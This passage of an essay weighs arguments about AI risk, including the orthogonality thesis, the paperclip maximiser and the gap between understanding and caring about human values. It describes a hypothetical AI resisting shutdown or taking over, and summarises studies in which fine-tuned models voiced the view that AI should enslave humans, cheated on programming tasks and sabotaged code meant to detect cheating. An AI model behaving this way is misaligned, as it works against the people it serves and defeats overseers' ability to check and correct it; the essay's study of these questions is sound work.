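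The orthogonality thesis, that an intelligent machine could have any goal, doesn't show which goals are likely. The argument that a machine will probably have a bad goal because hardly any possible goals leave room for people works only if the goal is chosen more or less at random. Developers choose what a model learns from and reward the answers they like, so the odds depend on how well that process works.

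MIRI's reply offered more than the orthogonality thesis. Gray pointed out that a system can achieve nearly any goal more easily if it keeps running, so an AI has a reason to stop people from switching it off even if nobody gave it an urge to survive. He also thought that commercial pressure would favour agents that pursue their objectives hard. These are good reasons to think a wrong goal would be dangerous, but they don't show how often training will produce one.

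Aaronson disliked the thesis for a more humane reason. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes him as saying that anyone who accepts its practical version "can't regard education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". One possible answer, from Gray's reply to Cegłowski, is that human empathy and restraint may depend on special features of the brain that a general problem-solver doesn't need. Education could then improve people by building on some decency they already have. An AI that learns from an enormous amount of human writing might pick up some of that decency, or might only learn to describe it.

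*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, bears on this. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a chosen set of questions. The effect went away when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

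A fairly small amount of training can therefore turn a model's apparent values nasty while leaving it clever, which is roughly what we would expect if the cautious claim were true. The result is harder to reconcile with the bold claim, because the bad values came from bad examples rather than arising at random, and the innocent explanation was enough to prevent them.

### Paperclips

The paperclip maximiser applies the other two ideas. According to *paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, it is meant to show that an AI could destroy humanity even if its designers were competent and meant no harm. The example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because people don't have strong feelings about paperclips, as they do about curing cancer. People who object that no company would want that many paperclips are treating the illustration as a forecast.

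Another version of *paperclip maximizer* explains why the machine wouldn't change its goal. It judges every choice by how many paperclips will result, and changing its goal would result in fewer. The same entry adds that the scenario doesn't require a fast takeoff. An AI of fairly ordinary ability might take over by some narrower method in a society that had already automated most of its work. A paperclip maximizer could therefore be dangerous even if Hanson is right about takeoff.

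Cegłowski compared this AI to the genie of folklore, who grants wishes so literally that people regret them. But a system clever enough to outwit humanity should also be clever enough to understand what the factory's owner meant. This is a better objection than the one Alexander was tired of hearing, that the AI would find paperclips silly, because it assumes only that the machine can understand an instruction.

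The usual reply is that understanding a goal is different from caring about it. A con man understands what his victim wants without caring about it. Similarly, the AI could know that its owner wanted only a few boxes of paperclips and still turn the owner into more of them, because its training made it want paperclips rather than to please the owner.

Cegłowski and MIRI came close to agreeing about what to do. Cegłowski asked how people who "can't even build a secure webcam" were going to write down the whole of ethics in code and get it right the first time. Gray said this was a good reason not to try. He wanted AI that had limited tasks and that people could correct when it went wrong. Cegłowski also argued that intelligence needn't come with ambition, citing a brilliant former roommate who did nothing but smoke and play *World of Warcraft*. Gray would have been happy with an unambitious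 AI, but he doubted that companies would pay for one.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, thought the distinction between understanding and caring had become too convenient. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he argued that MIRI's researchers should probably conclude that giving AI human values was easier than they had thought. People kept telling him he had missed the point, because MIRI had always expected an AI to understand human values and said the hard part would be getting it to care about them. Barnett replied that he understood the distinction, and was claiming that language models "actually execute our intended instructions", which concerns what they do as well as what they know. He added that this didn't solve the problem or make it very easy.

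Barnett was right that his critics were answering a different claim. In the paperclip story, a machine takes an ordinary request to a catastrophic extreme, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with an order of paperclips gets sensible help. MIRI's supporters should count that as at least some evidence against their view. The evidence is limited because a model that cares about its users and a model that has only learned which behaviour earns a reward would both be helpful in ordinary use, while the story is about a machine that no longer needs anyone's approval.

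Researchers can tell the two apart only by looking at what a model does outside the situations it trained on. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025). They taught a model some ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded, and even sabotaged code meant to help catch cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

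Literal-mindedness doesn't explain this very well, because a machine that cared only about its score should have behaved much the same with or without permission to cheat. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of agent it was from what cheating meant in each case. That is hopeful for anyone trying to train a good agent, but worrying if they reward the wrong thing without noticing.
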